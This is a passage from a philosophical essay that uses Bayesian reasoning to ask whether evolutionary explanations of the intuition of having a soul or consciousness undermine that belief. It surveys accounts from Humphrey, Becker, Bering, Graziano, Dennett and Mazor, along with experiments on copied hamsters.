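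How much confidence a person should lose also depends on how much they had gained from the intuition. Suppose someone always thought that people without souls would quite often imagine they had them, and so put P(E given not-H) at 0.6. The intuition would have raised their confidence in H to only 0.6, so they lose very little by accepting the evolutionary account. Someone who gave the intuition no weight loses nothing.

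Nobody is certain of any evolutionary account of this kind. Suppose you give the account 40% credence and keep the old figure of 0.1 for the case where it is wrong. P(E given not-H) is the weighted average, 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1, which is 0.42. On the imaginary planets, 90 species with souls and 42 without have the intuition, so the posterior is 90 out of 132, or about 0.68.

The 40% has to be the credence the account deserves before you count the intuition as evidence for it. The intuition is some evidence for the account, because people are more likely to have it if the account is true. If the 40% already includes that evidence, the correct figure is instead the average of the two posteriors, with 40% of the weight on 0.5 and 60% on 0.9, which is 0.74.

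H is still more likely than not at either figure, but the doubt is large enough to be worth following up. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi describes "gray cases", in which learning about a suspicious influence on a belief causes worry but doesn't justify giving the belief up. Yarandi argues that even then the believer has a good practical reason to do something about the worry.

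### Two ways to end in disbelief

Suppose other evidence makes the prior probability of H only 5%, so that 10 of the 200 species have souls. With the original likelihoods, 9 of those 10 have the intuition, and so do 19 of the other 190. The posterior is 9 out of 28, or about 0.32, and accepting the evolutionary account returns it to 0.05. With a prior of 0.2, the intuition raises the probability of H to about 0.69 and the account returns it to 0.2, so someone who accepts the account goes from thinking that people probably have souls to thinking that they probably don't. The account only removes the support the intuition gave H, and H is now improbable because of whatever made the prior low.

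A low prior is easiest to defend when people can count cases, as they could with the rustles that startle the jumpy animal. If predators cause few of the rustles and the animal's detector responds to all of them, the animal would be right to think that no predator is there, even as it runs away.

There is no frequency data on souls, so the prior has to rest on argument. A physicalist might say that brain scientists have never measured any trace of a soul, or that a claim that adds a new kind of thing to the world should start out less probable than one that doesn't. A believer will dispute both points. More specific claims usually deserve lower priors. If there were ten rival accounts of what happens to a soul after death, and only intuition to choose between them, each would start at no more than 0.1. In Yeo's model, both sides have to accept the same prior, so neither can simply assume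 a value that favors its own conclusion.

The other way to reach disbelief is if the intuition is more likely when H is false than when H is true, which makes it evidence against H. If P(E given H) is 0.6 and P(E given not-H) is 0.9, a prior of 0.5 falls to 0.4. With more extreme figures, 0.3 and 0.8, Yeo gets a posterior of 0.27.

This condition is much harder to satisfy, since the intuition has to be more common *because* its content is false. Being false and useful is not enough. If feeling that you have a soul made you braver, it would presumably do so whether or not you had one, so selection would favor the feeling equally in both cases. The alarm clock that secretly sets itself fast does meet the condition, since when it shows seven o'clock you can be fairly sure that it isn't seven. Soldiers' certainty of victory could meet it too, and so be a bad sign, if commanders worked hardest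 to instill it before the most desperate battles. Yeo knows of no real moral intuition like this and offers only an imaginary demon who knows the moral truth and wants people to get it wrong. It is also hard to think of an evolutionary reason why creatures without souls would be especially prone to feel that they have them.

The calculation so far assumes that the evolutionary account bears on H only through the intuition. Yeo compares this to learning that a medical test is unreliable before any patient has taken it, which should not change your opinion of anyone's health. Sometimes the assumption fails. Defenders of third-factor replies think that the facts in the evolutionary story make the belief more likely to be true. If the account raised the probability of H from 0.5 to 0.6, the posterior would be 0.6 instead of 0.5. As Yeo observes, these defenders typically admit that the link could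 be weak, so the useful question is how much it raises the probability. The research behind an evolutionary account could also lower the probability of H. If research on the soul intuition showed that brain activity is enough to produce thought, that finding would count directly against souls. It would be a rebutting defeater, but it would come from the neuroscience and not from the evolutionary story.

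### Insensitivity, luck and expected error

Philosophers who agree that a belief's origin can be troubling disagree about why. *You just believe that because* (White 2010) begins with an origin that isn't troubling. White believes that Tom has a baby boy because he remembers that the child's name is Owen. His memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it.

What causes a belief is sometimes not a reason to hold it. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose to study at Oxford over Harvard. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates sentences that are true because of what their words mean from those that are true because of how the world is. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although they knew the same arguments. This disturbed Cohen, because where he had studied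 was no reason to think the distinction sound. In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) uses his case to ask when such a discovery should make someone less confident in a belief.

According to Vavova, White holds that whatever force the discovery has comes from disagreement, since intelligent people weighed the same arguments and reached the opposite conclusion. Vavova replies that a belief's origin can be worrying even when nobody disagrees. If a dictator had brainwashed everybody, universal agreement would be no comfort. The same goes for an intuition that evolution gave to the whole species, since if our history had gone differently, there might be no creatures on Earth capable of disagreeing with us. She seems right. The case of the soul depends on how likely people would be to have the intuition if it were false, and this probability can be high even if every human being shares the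 intuition.

There are at least three other diagnoses. A belief may be insensitive, meaning that you would still have held it had it been false. It may be true by luck, meaning that you could easily have believed something false instead. Or you may have positive reason to expect that you are in error. McKay finds versions of the insensitivity and luck charges among evolutionary debunkers, along with the complaint that the facts played no causal role in producing the belief. That last complaint is too broad on its own, because it would also discredit the belief that the sun will rise tomorrow, which tomorrow's sunrise plays no part in causing.

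Consider Nina, who reads in a field guide that a certain wild mushroom is poisonous. It is.

Suppose the publisher, fearing lawsuits, prints "poisonous" beside every wild mushroom. Nina's belief is insensitive, because she would have read the same thing if the mushroom had been harmless. But her belief isn't true by luck, since the mushroom is poisonous by nature and the guide would have labeled it poisonous in any case. The policy also gives her no reason to think the mushroom is harmless. When she learns of the policy, she should go back to whatever she thought before she opened the guide.

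Now suppose that the guide is accurate, but Nina picked it without looking from a shelf where most of the guides were full of mistakes. Her belief is not insensitive, because the guide would have listed the mushroom as harmless if it had been. But her belief is true partly by luck, since she could easily have picked a bad guide. If she doesn't know which kind she has, she ought to worry. If a botanist tells her that hers is accurate, she can stop worrying, even though she was lucky to pick it.

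Finally, suppose that the guide is accurate and was the only one on sale, but a normally reliable bookseller wrongly tells Nina that the printer swapped the symbols for "poisonous" and "harmless". Her belief is neither insensitive nor lucky, but she now has positive reason to expect that it is false, and should think that the mushroom is probably harmless. The bookseller's remark is what Mogensen calls a hybrid defeater, because it undercuts her belief by discrediting the guide and also rebuts it by giving her evidence that the mushroom is harmless.

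Natural selection, as most debunkers describe it, is like the nervous publisher in that it would have produced the intuition whether or not it was true. The two likelihoods are therefore equal, which leaves people with their priors. This also explains why insensitivity doesn't always undermine a belief. Your belief that you are not a brain in a vat, with a computer feeding you false experiences, is insensitive, because you would hold it even if you were a brain in a vat. You can still reasonably believe it if you thought the vat very unlikely to begin with.

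Mogensen worries that our intuitions are accidents of ancestry, so that people could easily have had different ones while the facts stayed the same. In Yeo's model, learning this lowers P(E given H), the probability that people have the intuition if it is true. Suppose the prior is 0.5 and P(E given not-H) is 0.1. If P(E given H) falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the posterior drops from 0.9 to about 0.83. Learning that the intuition is insensitive, meaning that people would have it even if it were false, instead raises P(E given not-H). If that rises from 0.1 to 0.5 while P(E given H) stays at 0.9, the posterior drops to about 0.64. For a fixed prior, the posterior depends on the ratio between the two likelihoods, which starts at 9 to 1 and falls to 5 to 1 in the first case and 1.8 to 1 in the second. Yeo proves that a small rise in P(E given not-H) always lowers the posterior more than an equal fall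 in P(E given H), provided that the intuition counted in favor of H to begin with.

Insensitivity is hard to define for claims that, if true, must be true in every possible world. Many philosophers think basic moral claims are like this, and it is hard to make sense of what people would have believed if such a claim had been false. Probabilities avoid this problem because they can measure a person's uncertainty. For example, someone who doesn't know whether a large number is prime can still ask how likely a faulty calculator would be to display "prime" if the number weren't prime.

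Vavova argues that an irrelevant influence matters when it gives you good reason to think that you are mistaken. Suppose you watch a video in an experiment, then read data that convince you that pets relieve the suffering of chronically ill elderly patients. The researchers later tell you that they hid cues in half of the participants' videos, that everyone who saw the cues read the data as the cues suggested, and that they can't tell which group you were in. You can't reasonably reply that pets do help, that you believe they do, and that you were therefore lucky enough to see the video without the cues. The experimenter could reasonably say the same about her own belief, because she has no evidence that anyone hid cues in a video she watched, while you have learned that there is a 50% chance that your video contained them.

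Vavova counts people as mistaken if they believe something false, but also if they are unreliable, irrational or overconfident. Nina has reason to think she is mistaken in this broad sense when she learns about the nervous publisher, even though she has no reason to think that the mushroom is harmless. Similarly, an evolutionary account of the soul intuition would give people reason to think that the intuition is unreliable about souls. They would also need a low prior probability for souls, or the equivalent of swapped symbols, to have reason to think that there are none.

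### What may a person assume when estimating the probabilities?

We can't use the intuition in dispute to estimate these probabilities. A believer might argue that P(E given not-H) is low because a good God would not let creatures without souls feel that they had them. If the believer's only reason for believing in God is a similar intuition, the believer is reasoning much like Alex, who trusted his eyes about the geese because he could see them. The independence requirement says that when evidence casts doubt on a belief, you must set aside that belief and everything that rests on it while you judge how likely you are to be wrong.

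Vavova distinguishes a strict version of the requirement from a modest one like Koon's. The strict version requires you to lower your confidence unless you have good independent reason to think that you are *not* mistaken, while the modest version requires this only if you have good independent reason to think that you *are*. White objects that something like the strict version underlies traditional arguments for skepticism, and concludes that it must sometimes be legitimate to rely on your own reasoning without outside support. Vavova agrees that the strict version leads to skepticism but thinks White gives up too much, since the modest version avoids the problem.

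She illustrates the difference with two conversations. In one, a friend says that you might both be brains in vats. In the other, the friend tells you that she flipped a coin yesterday to decide whether to put your brain in a vat, and won't say how it landed. Only the second conversation gives you evidence of error. Under the strict version, you would have to doubt everything even if neither conversation had happened.

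Vavova also imagines that everything Cohen believes rests on the analytic/synthetic distinction. If he set the distinction aside, he would have to set aside all his other beliefs too, and would have nothing left with which to judge whether Oxford had misled him. The strict version would still require him to make that judgment and to lower his confidence because he couldn't, while the modest version would let him stay as confident as he was.

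This principle may look too lenient, because it would also let a cult member whose every belief rests on the leader's word keep those beliefs. Vavova would answer that it covers only local error, such as being wrong about one subject, and doesn't address whether people should worry that they are wrong about everything. In terms of Bayes' rule, someone considering whether all their beliefs are wrong can't assign a prior or estimate the likelihoods, because both depend on background beliefs. The fact that they can't complete the calculation doesn't show that their beliefs would survive it.

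Vavova's *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision* poses a dilemma for evolutionary debunkers of morality. If they ask people to set aside all their moral beliefs, nobody can tell whether evolved moral intuitions are likely to be mistaken. If they let people keep some moral beliefs, people can use those to correct errors in the rest. Either way, Vavova thinks, it doesn't follow that all moral beliefs are undermined.

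The first half of this dilemma is the objection that Koon answered with the story of Pete and the defective metronome. Koon's and Vavova's positions look less opposed under Bayes' rule. Pete has learned that the box is as likely to click when there is no morphic resonance field as when there is one, so he should return to his prior. He has gained no evidence that there are no fields, and Koon says only that Pete should become agnostic. Vavova is right that Pete can't show that the clicks are wrong, but he can stop relying on them without showing that.

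Pete does have to assume that morphic resonance fields, whatever they are, don't make metronomes click. This is reasonable for an arbitrary device and an unknown field, but people often dispute the corresponding assumption in the cases that matter to debunkers. A moral realist may deny that the pressures toward cooperation were unconnected with moral truth. A dualist may hold that the soul does our thinking, so that creatures without souls would have no intuitions and P(E given not-H) would be close to zero. The debunker can ask what supports this theory. If it rests on the intuition that minds are separate from bodies, the dualist has to set it aside along with the intuition. If it rests on an independent argument, such as one from the failure of brain science to explain reasoning, the dualist can keep it, and the two sides must settle whether the argument is any good before they can agree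 on the probability.

We would need fewer such assumptions if we had direct evidence about how an intuition works. Yeo adopts the philosopher O'Neill's point that evidence about what causes a belief within a person's lifetime takes priority over evidence about its evolutionary causes. If psychologists could establish how reliable the mechanism is today, we would learn nothing more about its reliability from its evolutionary history. A debunker who lowers the belief's probability once for each kind of evidence counts the same unreliability twice.

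The philosopher Thomas Kelly rejects the independence requirement and would weigh the suspect beliefs along with all the other evidence. Koon notes that even on Kelly's view, evidence of unreliability will often be enough to defeat a belief.

The requirement is hardest to apply to consciousness. People can set aside the intuition that they have souls and still use everything they know about brains, animals and evolution to estimate the probabilities. It is less clear what they would have left if they set aside the belief that they have experiences, since they learned about brains, animals and evolution by seeing, hearing and reading. If those observations count as evidence only because someone consciously experienced them, all of that knowledge rests on the belief in consciousness, and nobody can evaluate the belief independently. If they count as evidence because they carried information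 from the world to people's brains, whether or not anyone felt anything, the evaluation can go ahead. Some realists would object to an earlier step of the calculation, because they think people know their own consciousness directly and do not infer it from an intuition.

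## Why might natural selection have made people feel special?

An evolutionary debunking argument needs an account of how evolution produced the belief in question. Psychologists and philosophers have proposed several accounts for the sense of being special, and they disagree about what natural selection favored. Some think it favored the feeling itself, because people who felt special lived longer or behaved better. Others think the feeling is a by-product of brain systems that evolved to do something else. The most recent account is that people convince themselves they feel special because they benefit from appearing to feel that way.

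### Sensations that make life worth living

In *Getting the Measure of Consciousness* (2008), the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey compares consciousness to an optical trick. He describes a wooden object that looks, from one spot, like a solid triangle whose sides could not meet. Someone standing there might ask how such a triangle can exist. Anyone who sees the object from another side realizes that no such triangle exists and asks how the object came to look like one. Humphrey thinks that people who ask how the redness of a tomato can exist in a brain are stuck at the first spot, because nobody can look at their own experience from another side. He wants to explain why sensations seem to have such strange properties, not how they could really have them.

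In Humphrey's explanation, our very early ancestors responded to touch with bodily reactions, such as pulling away. Over time the response stopped reaching the muscles and became something like an inner grimace or smile. The brain monitors the commands it issues for this response, and the animal experiences the result as a sensation. The circuits also feed their output back into themselves. Humphrey has a hunch that their activity settles into patterns that take more than four dimensions to describe, and that this makes sensations seem immaterial. He doesn't claim to know how the brain does it, but he expects the activity to look unremarkable to a neuroscientist studying it from outside, just as the wooden object would look unremarkable lying on a bench.

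The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked why natural selection would have produced consciousness, since as far as anybody knows we could do everything we do without it. Humphrey answers that Fodor expects consciousness to provide a new skill, as wings provide flight, when it may only encourage animals to do things they could have done anyway. Humphrey thinks conscious animals enjoy their sensations, take an interest in the world that provides them, and acquire an enhanced sense of their "own metaphysical importance", so they find life more worth living. His evidence is mainly that people like being conscious, and he regrets that scientists have neglected the fieldwork that could test the idea.

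In *Soul Dust*, Humphrey extends this account to souls. According to Adam Zeman's review in Standpoint, *What Is It Like To Be Conscious?*, the book dates the first step to about 300 million years ago, in the primitive reptiles from which we descend. Much later, humans developed a fuller self, with memories, plans and a life story. That self seems to be private, free and able to fill the world with color. People who know that their bodies will die come to think of this self as an immaterial soul that might survive, and they suppose that other people have one too. Closer to Truth's *Humphrey's Mental Representations and Brain Attractors* reports his more recent hunch that mammals and birds are conscious but lizards and frogs are not. Birds are more closely related to lizards than to mammals, so if he is right, consciousness either evolved twice or disappeared in lizards.

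The philosopher Galen Strawson, reviewing *Soul Dust* in The Guardian (2011), objects that natural selection could have given animals an intense instinct of self-preservation without using consciousness. A fly, for example, can dodge a swatter without being enchanted by its own existence. An animal with many options may need more than reflexes, because it has to care about its future. But a strong desire to live would meet that need, and would presumably work as well if the animal's sensations seemed ordinary to it. The theory still has to explain what advantage their unearthly quality adds.

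Strawson also doubts that people are as delighted with themselves as the theory implies. Zeman similarly notes that many people often find life hard to enjoy, but he expects Humphrey to reply that consciousness makes life worth living only as often as it needs to. That reply is fair, though it makes the theory harder to test.

### A defense against the fear of death

The cultural anthropologist Ernest Becker connected the sense of being special with the knowledge that we will die. In *The denial of death*, Becker (1973) starts from the body's tendency to protect itself against anything foreign. He argues that an organism with this tendency will see itself as the most important thing there is if it becomes aware of itself as a unique individual with a name. Because humans also measure their worth in symbols, they can want an unlimited amount of it. In his account, small children fight over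 who got more juice because they can't bear to come second, and adults hide the same "ache of cosmic specialness" behind a bank balance or a slightly better house.

A society eases this ache by giving its members a part in something that will outlast them, such as a temple, a skyscraper or a family that spans three generations. Becker thinks scientific societies do this as much as religious ones, in the hope that science, money and goods will make humans count for more than other animals. Religions can also promise literal survival. Mazor (2025), in *Mind-body dualism as social signalling*, interprets Becker as saying that belief in an immaterial soul evolved to help people cope with their fear of death. Plato's *Phaedo*, one of the oldest written defenses of the soul, fits this view because it is set in the hours before Socrates' execution. In it, Socrates tells his friend Crito that only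 his body will be buried.

If belief in a soul or a god relieves the fear of death, belief and fear should be related. *Ernest Becker's Psychology of Religion Forty Years On* (Jong, 2014) cites a review of 137 studies. Religious people feared death less in over half of them and more in about a tenth, and the rest found no relationship or were inconclusive. Jong and two colleagues suspected that the results were mixed because most participants were religious American students, so they studied about 150 religious and nonreligious people. Among religious participants, those with stronger beliefs feared death less. Among the nonreligious, those who leaned more toward belief feared it more. This fits the idea that fear pushes people toward belief and belief then relieves the fear, but a correlation can't show what causes what.

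The experimental evidence has held up poorly. The psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed Becker's ideas into terror management theory, which predicts that people will hold more strongly to their own culture's values after being reminded that they will die. Jong counted nearly 300 published studies in its favor. In several, religious people reported stronger faith after such a reminder, but the results for nonreligious people varied. They became more skeptical in two studies, while in another, atheists did not change and agnostics became more religious.

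*Many Labs 4* (2019) then repeated a classic 1994 experiment in 21 laboratories, with 2,220 participants, and failed to reproduce the effect under any conditions. The later version, which covers 17 laboratories and 1,550 participants after exclusions, also failed to reproduce it. *Managing the terror of publication bias* (Chen, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) assessed at least 643 studies of death reminders and describes the evidence from recent replications as conflicting. Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) suggests that this analysis may discredit terror management theory for good.

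These failures concern how a brief reminder of death affects people's values, and nobody has tested in this way whether a lifelong belief in the soul makes death less frightening. But the experiments on religious faith used the same kind of reminder, so they no longer provide much support either. Even if the effect is real, it might have another cause. *Normative Bias and Adaptive Challenges* (2005) accepts that people become more loyal to their group's ideology after encountering death-related material, but proposes that the psychology of coalitions explains this, not a fear peculiar to humans.

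Buss (1997), in *Human Social Motivation in Evolutionary Perspective*, objects that the theory treats survival as the master motive, when survival matters to selection only as a means to reproduction. A peacock's tail attracts predators and uses a lot of energy, but it evolved because it attracts mates. He also asks why awareness of death should cause paralyzing terror, rather than careful planning or a burst of promiscuity. Human fears mostly concern particular dangers, such as snakes, heights and strangers. If the terror did impair people, selection could have produced a simpler remedy than the half-dozen complicated mechanisms the theory proposes.

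That last objection seems the most serious for the claim that belief in the soul is an adaptation. A comforting belief would have helped people reproduce only if fear of death was stopping them from finding food, mates or allies, and there is little reason to think it was. Becker could still be right that people find the idea of a soul attractive because they fear death. Selection would then have produced only the fear, and people would have invented the comfort themselves. They could keep believing in the soul because, unlike the belief that you have plenty of food, that belief is hard to check.

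### Dead people who are still watching

In *The folk psychology of souls*, the psychologist Jesse Bering argues that humans evolved a mental system dedicated to three illusions: that minds survive death, that someone designed each of us for a purpose, and that natural events carry messages. He proposes that this system is an adaptation that works by restraining people rather than comforting them. For example, a man who cheats his brother and then loses his roof in a storm may feel that someone is sending him a message.

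Part of the explanation is that nobody can imagine having no thoughts. We work out what other people are thinking by imagining ourselves in their position, so we tend to picture the dead as still wanting and knowing things. Bering thinks this became useful once people had language. One witness to a theft could then tell everyone, so a thief who wrongly thought nobody was around could lose the whole group's trust. A person who felt that a dead grandmother was watching would miss a few safe opportunities to steal but would also avoid some ruinous mistakes. An animal that runs from harmless rustles makes a similar trade-off.

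The main difficulty is showing that a dedicated system exists. The limit on imagination would by itself produce belief in surviving minds, as a by-product of the ordinary ability to understand other people, and parents or priests could then use that belief to make people behave. Buss reserves "adaptation" for a mechanism that evolved because it repeatedly solved a specific problem of survival or reproduction. Bering's proposal meets the requirement of a specific problem better than terror management theory does, because it identifies the threat to a thief's reputation, but a general fear of getting caught would also solve that problem.

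It is also unclear whether people think of the dead as pure minds. The philosopher K. Mitch Hodge argues in *Mind-Body Dualism as Applied to Supernatural Agents* (Cognition and Culture) that mind-body dualism does not adequately describe how people think about the dead or other supernatural beings. Ghosts in stories can pass through walls, but they still walk and usually have faces and clothes. If Hodge is right, explaining why people believe in an afterlife does not by itself explain why they believe in an immaterial soul.

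### Mental models that leave things out

The psychologists Paul Bloom and Iris Berent think that dualism has no function. As Mazor summarizes their view, the brain uses one set of assumptions to predict what objects will do and another to predict what agents will do. It predicts a ball's path down a hill from physical quantities such as size and mass, and a shopper's path between the shelves from what the shopper wants and believes. Each set works well for its own purpose, but people are both objects and agents, and the two descriptions of them have almost nothing in common. This leaves us with the impression that a person is made of two things, a body and a soul.

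This account explains why dualism is widespread without requiring that it ever helped anyone. It also allows for physicalists. Berent's *How to Tell a Dualist?* compares two people who both like their coffee cheap and tasty. One goes to an expensive café and the other to a cheap one, because they rank the two preferences differently. Similarly, a physicalist can feel the pull of dualism but be swayed more by something else, such as training in neuroscience. The article adds that the pull is "soft" and mixes with essentialism, the tendency to think that living things have an innate inner nature. People's ideas about the supernatural are therefore hybrids, which may explain why they imagine ghosts with faces.

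But a clash between two ways of thinking about something does not automatically make people believe in two things. A chess player predicts a bishop's moves from the rules and the opponent's plans, and a carpenter would describe the same piece by its wood and weight, but neither concludes that it contains something immaterial. Bloom and Berent need some further reason why the clash feels different when it concerns people. Their account also explains belief in souls better than it explains why consciousness seems puzzling, because the assumptions we use to predict agents are about beliefs and desires, while the hard problem is about experiences such as the feeling of pain or the look of red.

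The neuroscientist Michael Graziano's account concerns consciousness more directly. The brain keeps a body schema, a simplified model that tracks where the limbs are and helps control them. According to Mazor, Graziano thinks the brain keeps a similar model of attention, the process by which it prioritizes some signals over others. This model helps the brain control its attention, but representing the neurons involved would add no benefit. The model therefore depicts attention as an immaterial force that comes out of the eyes and makes people act. On his account, when we say we have an inner awareness that no physical process could explain, we are describing our attention as the model depicts it.

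A model of attention can be useful without including neurons, but it is harder to see why people would conclude from this omission that awareness is immaterial. The body schema leaves out cells and tendons, and nobody concludes that their arms are immaterial. Graziano can answer that the model of attention depicts a force with no substance, rather than just leaving out what the force is made of. But then he has to explain why the brain would build such a model when one that included nothing about substance would control attention equally well.

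Daniel Dennett, the philosopher who wrote about misbelief with McKay, compared consciousness to the display on a computer screen. Icons such as folders and a trash can help people use the machine by hiding almost everything that happens inside it. Chalmers notes that Dennett calls consciousness a "user illusion" of this kind. For Dennett, the illusion exists largely because people have to explain themselves to others, and sometimes keep things from them, so they need a short, edited version of what is going on in their heads. They then mistake that version for what is actually going on.

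This explains why people know so little about how their own minds work, but like Graziano's account, it doesn't explain why experience would seem nonphysical. A dentist only needs to hear "my tooth hurts", which leaves out the nerves but doesn't have to suggest that pain could not be an event in them. If the illusion grew out of conversation, it is also unclear what animals that can't converse have instead, though Dennett can say that only beings who describe their minds will be puzzled by them.

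In both accounts, selection favors a useful model, and the mistaken impression is a side effect, like the distortion in the car mirror.

### Believing what it pays to say

Mazor argues that none of the existing accounts explains why people treat consciousness as morally important. He and Lucius Caviola developed an alternative that begins with three intuitions, each of which supports a part of morality.

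People feel that experience is something more than brain activity, and they care about other beings largely to the extent that they think those beings can feel. People also feel that they could have been someone else, with a different body, which helps them judge fairly. One writer remarks that there is no sense in which he could have been a chicken on an industrial farm, but that his objection to battery cages depends on imagining that he was one. And people feel that they control their actions in a way that goes beyond events in their brains, which helps them decide who deserves blame. In 1973, for example, a British court accepted that the nurse William Quick was not responsible for assaulting a patient, because his blood sugar had been so low that his behavior was involuntary.

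Mazor rejects the explanation that people are born dualists because tribes of dualists cooperated better than other tribes, on the grounds that it ignores competition within a tribe. Suppose that a tribe has ten members, and that each dualist gives one unit of food to a joint effort. Each unit given produces three, and all ten members share the total equally. If everyone is a dualist, each gets three units back and ends up two ahead. If one of them is replaced by a mutant who is a physicalist, has fewer moral scruples and gives nothing, the other nine produce 27 units, so everyone receives 2.7. The physicalist ends up 2.7 ahead and the dualists only 1.7. The physicalist will tend to leave more children, and after enough generations the tribe will consist of physicalists who produce nothing. Selection between tribes could prevent this only if tribes of physicalists died out faster than physicalists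 spread within tribes.

He suggests that people first evolved an expectation that dualists, who believe in irreducible experience, selves and free will, are more likely to care about others, judge fairly and accept responsibility. To the extent that this was accurate, people who expected it chose better friends and mates, so the expectation benefited individuals as well as their tribes. A mutant who preferred physicalists would have ended up with worse partners. Once most people preferred dualists, everyone had a reason to sound like one. In the tribe of ten, the physicalist's advantage over the others disappears if being avoided deprives the physicalist of more than one unit of food.

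This explains what people say in public, but not why they also feel like dualists in private. Sexual selection may have made dualism innate, since dualists would have been more attractive as mates. Mazor thinks there was too little time for this, as it would be unusual for such an abstract belief to become innate so quickly. The closest parallel is our understanding that other people act on their beliefs and desires, but that had much longer to evolve, since we probably share it with apes and crows.

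He prefers the idea that nobody is born a dualist, and that we deceive ourselves because the best way to convince others that we believe something is to believe it. It is hard to see how a single, unified mind could fool itself, so he describes the mind as a collection of modules that don't share all their information. One of them acts like a press secretary, who explains decisions to the public and does the job better for not knowing the real reasons. Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson, in a book on hidden motives, apply this to laughter. People believe that they laugh because something is funny, but they also laugh at their boss's bad jokes, and the laughter would be less useful if they knew why. On this view, our conviction that experience is more than brain activity began as a way of seeming kind and trustworthy.

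The theory's weak point is the link between dualism and good character. A selfish person can say that there is more to us than our brains as easily as a kind one, and can be just as good at self-deception. If everyone sends the signal, people can no longer use it to judge whom to trust, and they would have no reason to go on preferring those who send it. Mazor replies that dualist beliefs may make people behave better, which would keep the signal partly reliable. But he acknowledges that the studies linking such beliefs to helpfulness rely on self-reports, such as ratings of how likely participants would be to help a homeless person. Participants may only want to look helpful. He and Caviola are testing some of the theory's predictions, and he says that he has put it in its most radical form to start a discussion.

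His argument about time is also in tension with his own account. If an abstract belief about minds could not have become innate so quickly, it is hard to see how an abstract belief about *dualists* could have. The account is more consistent if children learn from the people around them which beliefs make a good impression, and natural selection provided only the desire to impress others and the capacity for self-deception.

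### Which beliefs the accounts explain, and whether truth matters

The accounts don't all explain the same beliefs. Even if a belief about souls or consciousness is false on a given account, it is usually a response to something real, shown in the last column.

| Source of the belief | Kind of explanation | Beliefs it explains best | What the belief responds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enchanting sensations | Adaptation | One's own worth; that consciousness is unearthly | The body's reactions to stimuli |
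| Defense against fear of death | Adaptation | One's own worth; human worth; the soul | How frightening death is |
| System for representing souls | Adaptation | The soul and the afterlife | The risk of living witnesses |
| Clash between physics and psychology | By-product | The soul | How objects move and why agents act |
| Model of attention | By-product of a useful model | That consciousness is immaterial | Where attention is directed |
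| User illusion | By-product of a useful model | That consciousness is immaterial | Mental states worth reporting |
| Signal of good character | Self-deception | That experience, self and will are irreducible | What other people admire |

These accounts are weakest at explaining why people believe humans are superior to other animals. If dogs and parrots also have enchanting sensations, they may feel important too, and Humphrey's theory doesn't explain why humans would look down on them. Becker comes closest, with his claim that cultures exist partly to make humans count for more than other animals, but that claim is about culture, not an inborn belief. An explanation of why each person feels important doesn't automatically explain why people think their species is superior, since a person can feel superior to other people as easily as to other animals.

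None of these accounts includes the existence of souls as a cause of the belief in souls. People would fear death as much, and belief in a watchful dead grandmother would be as effective a deterrent, if nobody survived death. A dualist might answer that we evolved separate assumptions for objects and agents because the world contains both bodies and souls. But assuming that a shopper wants bread helps predict where the shopper will go whether the desire is in a brain or a soul, so selection would have favored the assumption either way. It is no surprise that the accounts leave out souls, since all of them were meant to explain the belief without souls. The omission counts against souls as a cause only if one of the accounts is also well supported, and so far none is.

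Truth has a larger role in beliefs about consciousness. Graziano's model would be useless if it did not track attention, so someone who reports being aware of an apple is usually right that their brain is attending to an apple. If Graziano is right, the model is wrong about what awareness is made of. Humphrey's theory depends on creatures *liking* their sensations, and many people would say that nobody can like a sensation they don't feel. If so, his explanation requires experience to exist, and only its unearthly character is an illusion. Chalmers lists both men among those who have held or explored illusionist views, but says that, unlike Dennett, neither explicitly endorses illusionism.

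More than one of these accounts could be true, and Mazor thinks a full explanation of dualist intuitions will probably need his own account as well as those of Becker, Bloom and Graziano. But some of them make different predictions about children. If dualism comes from a clash between two systems that every child develops early, it should appear early in every society, whatever adults teach. If people adopt it because others admire it, children should acquire it as they learn what others admire, and it should be weaker in societies where nobody looks down on physicalists.

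## Is the sense of being special inborn or learned?

An evolutionary debunking argument can discredit a belief only if evolution gave people that belief, or at least a strong push toward it. Psychologists can't observe this directly, so they look at whether young children have the belief, whether people in every society have it, and whether adults fall back on it when they have no time to think. But learned abilities and habits can show the same signs. One-year-olds recognize words in their parents' language, people in every known society cook, and literate adults can't look at a street sign without reading it. Inborn traits can also be missing at first, as beards are, and selection need not have favored them. Bones are white because of the minerals in them, not because whiteness helped animals survive or reproduce.

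### Copying a hamster

In 2012, the psychologist Bruce Hood and his colleagues showed five- and six-year-olds a machine with flashing lights and buzzers that could supposedly copy anything. The children met a live hamster and learned that it had a blue heart, a broken tooth and a marble in its stomach. The children then gave it memories by showing it a picture, whispering their names in its ear and tickling it. The experimenters used a hidden assistant and a second hamster to make it look as though the machine had copied the first. The children were more willing to say that the copy shared the first hamster's physical features than its memories.

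Forstmann and Burgmer (2015), in *Adults are intuitive mind-body dualists*, turned this into a written task for adults. In their first study, 98 people recruited online read six physical facts about a lab hamster called Jimmy, such as that he had a scar on his back, and six mental ones, such as that he was afraid of a cruel lab intern. They then read that scientists had scanned Jimmy molecule by molecule and built an identical hamster called Bert. Participants rated whether each fact was true of each hamster, from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes), with 4 meaning undecided.

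Participants rated Jimmy's mind and body similarly, but they were much less sure of Bert's mind than of his body. The difference was 1.09 standard deviations, and psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. Doubt about the machine does not fully explain it, because even the 29 participants who rated the two hamsters' bodies exactly alike gave Bert mental ratings 1.15 points lower than Jimmy's.

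Later studies changed the story. The table gives the average ratings of the copy in each version.

| What the machine copied or rebuilt | Participants | Physical traits | Mental traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamster, with the copy given its own name | 98 | 5.77 | 3.91 |
| Hamster, with no names | 58 | 5.63 | 4.45 |
| Human scientist | 67 | 6.26 | 4.92 |
| Robot | 55 | 5.93 | 5.94 |
| Hamster, destroyed and rebuilt elsewhere | 80 | 6.14 | 5.17 |
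| Hamster, rebuilt from new molecules | 83 | 6.15 | 5.30 |
| Hamster, rebuilt from its own molecules | 67 | 6.47 | 6.10 |

Participants thought the copy of the robot would keep its "mental" traits, which were things it could compute, such as the answer to a hard math puzzle. This shows that people don't simply distrust copies of complicated abilities. In a separate group, 23% thought such a robot had a mind, compared with 95% for the scientist.

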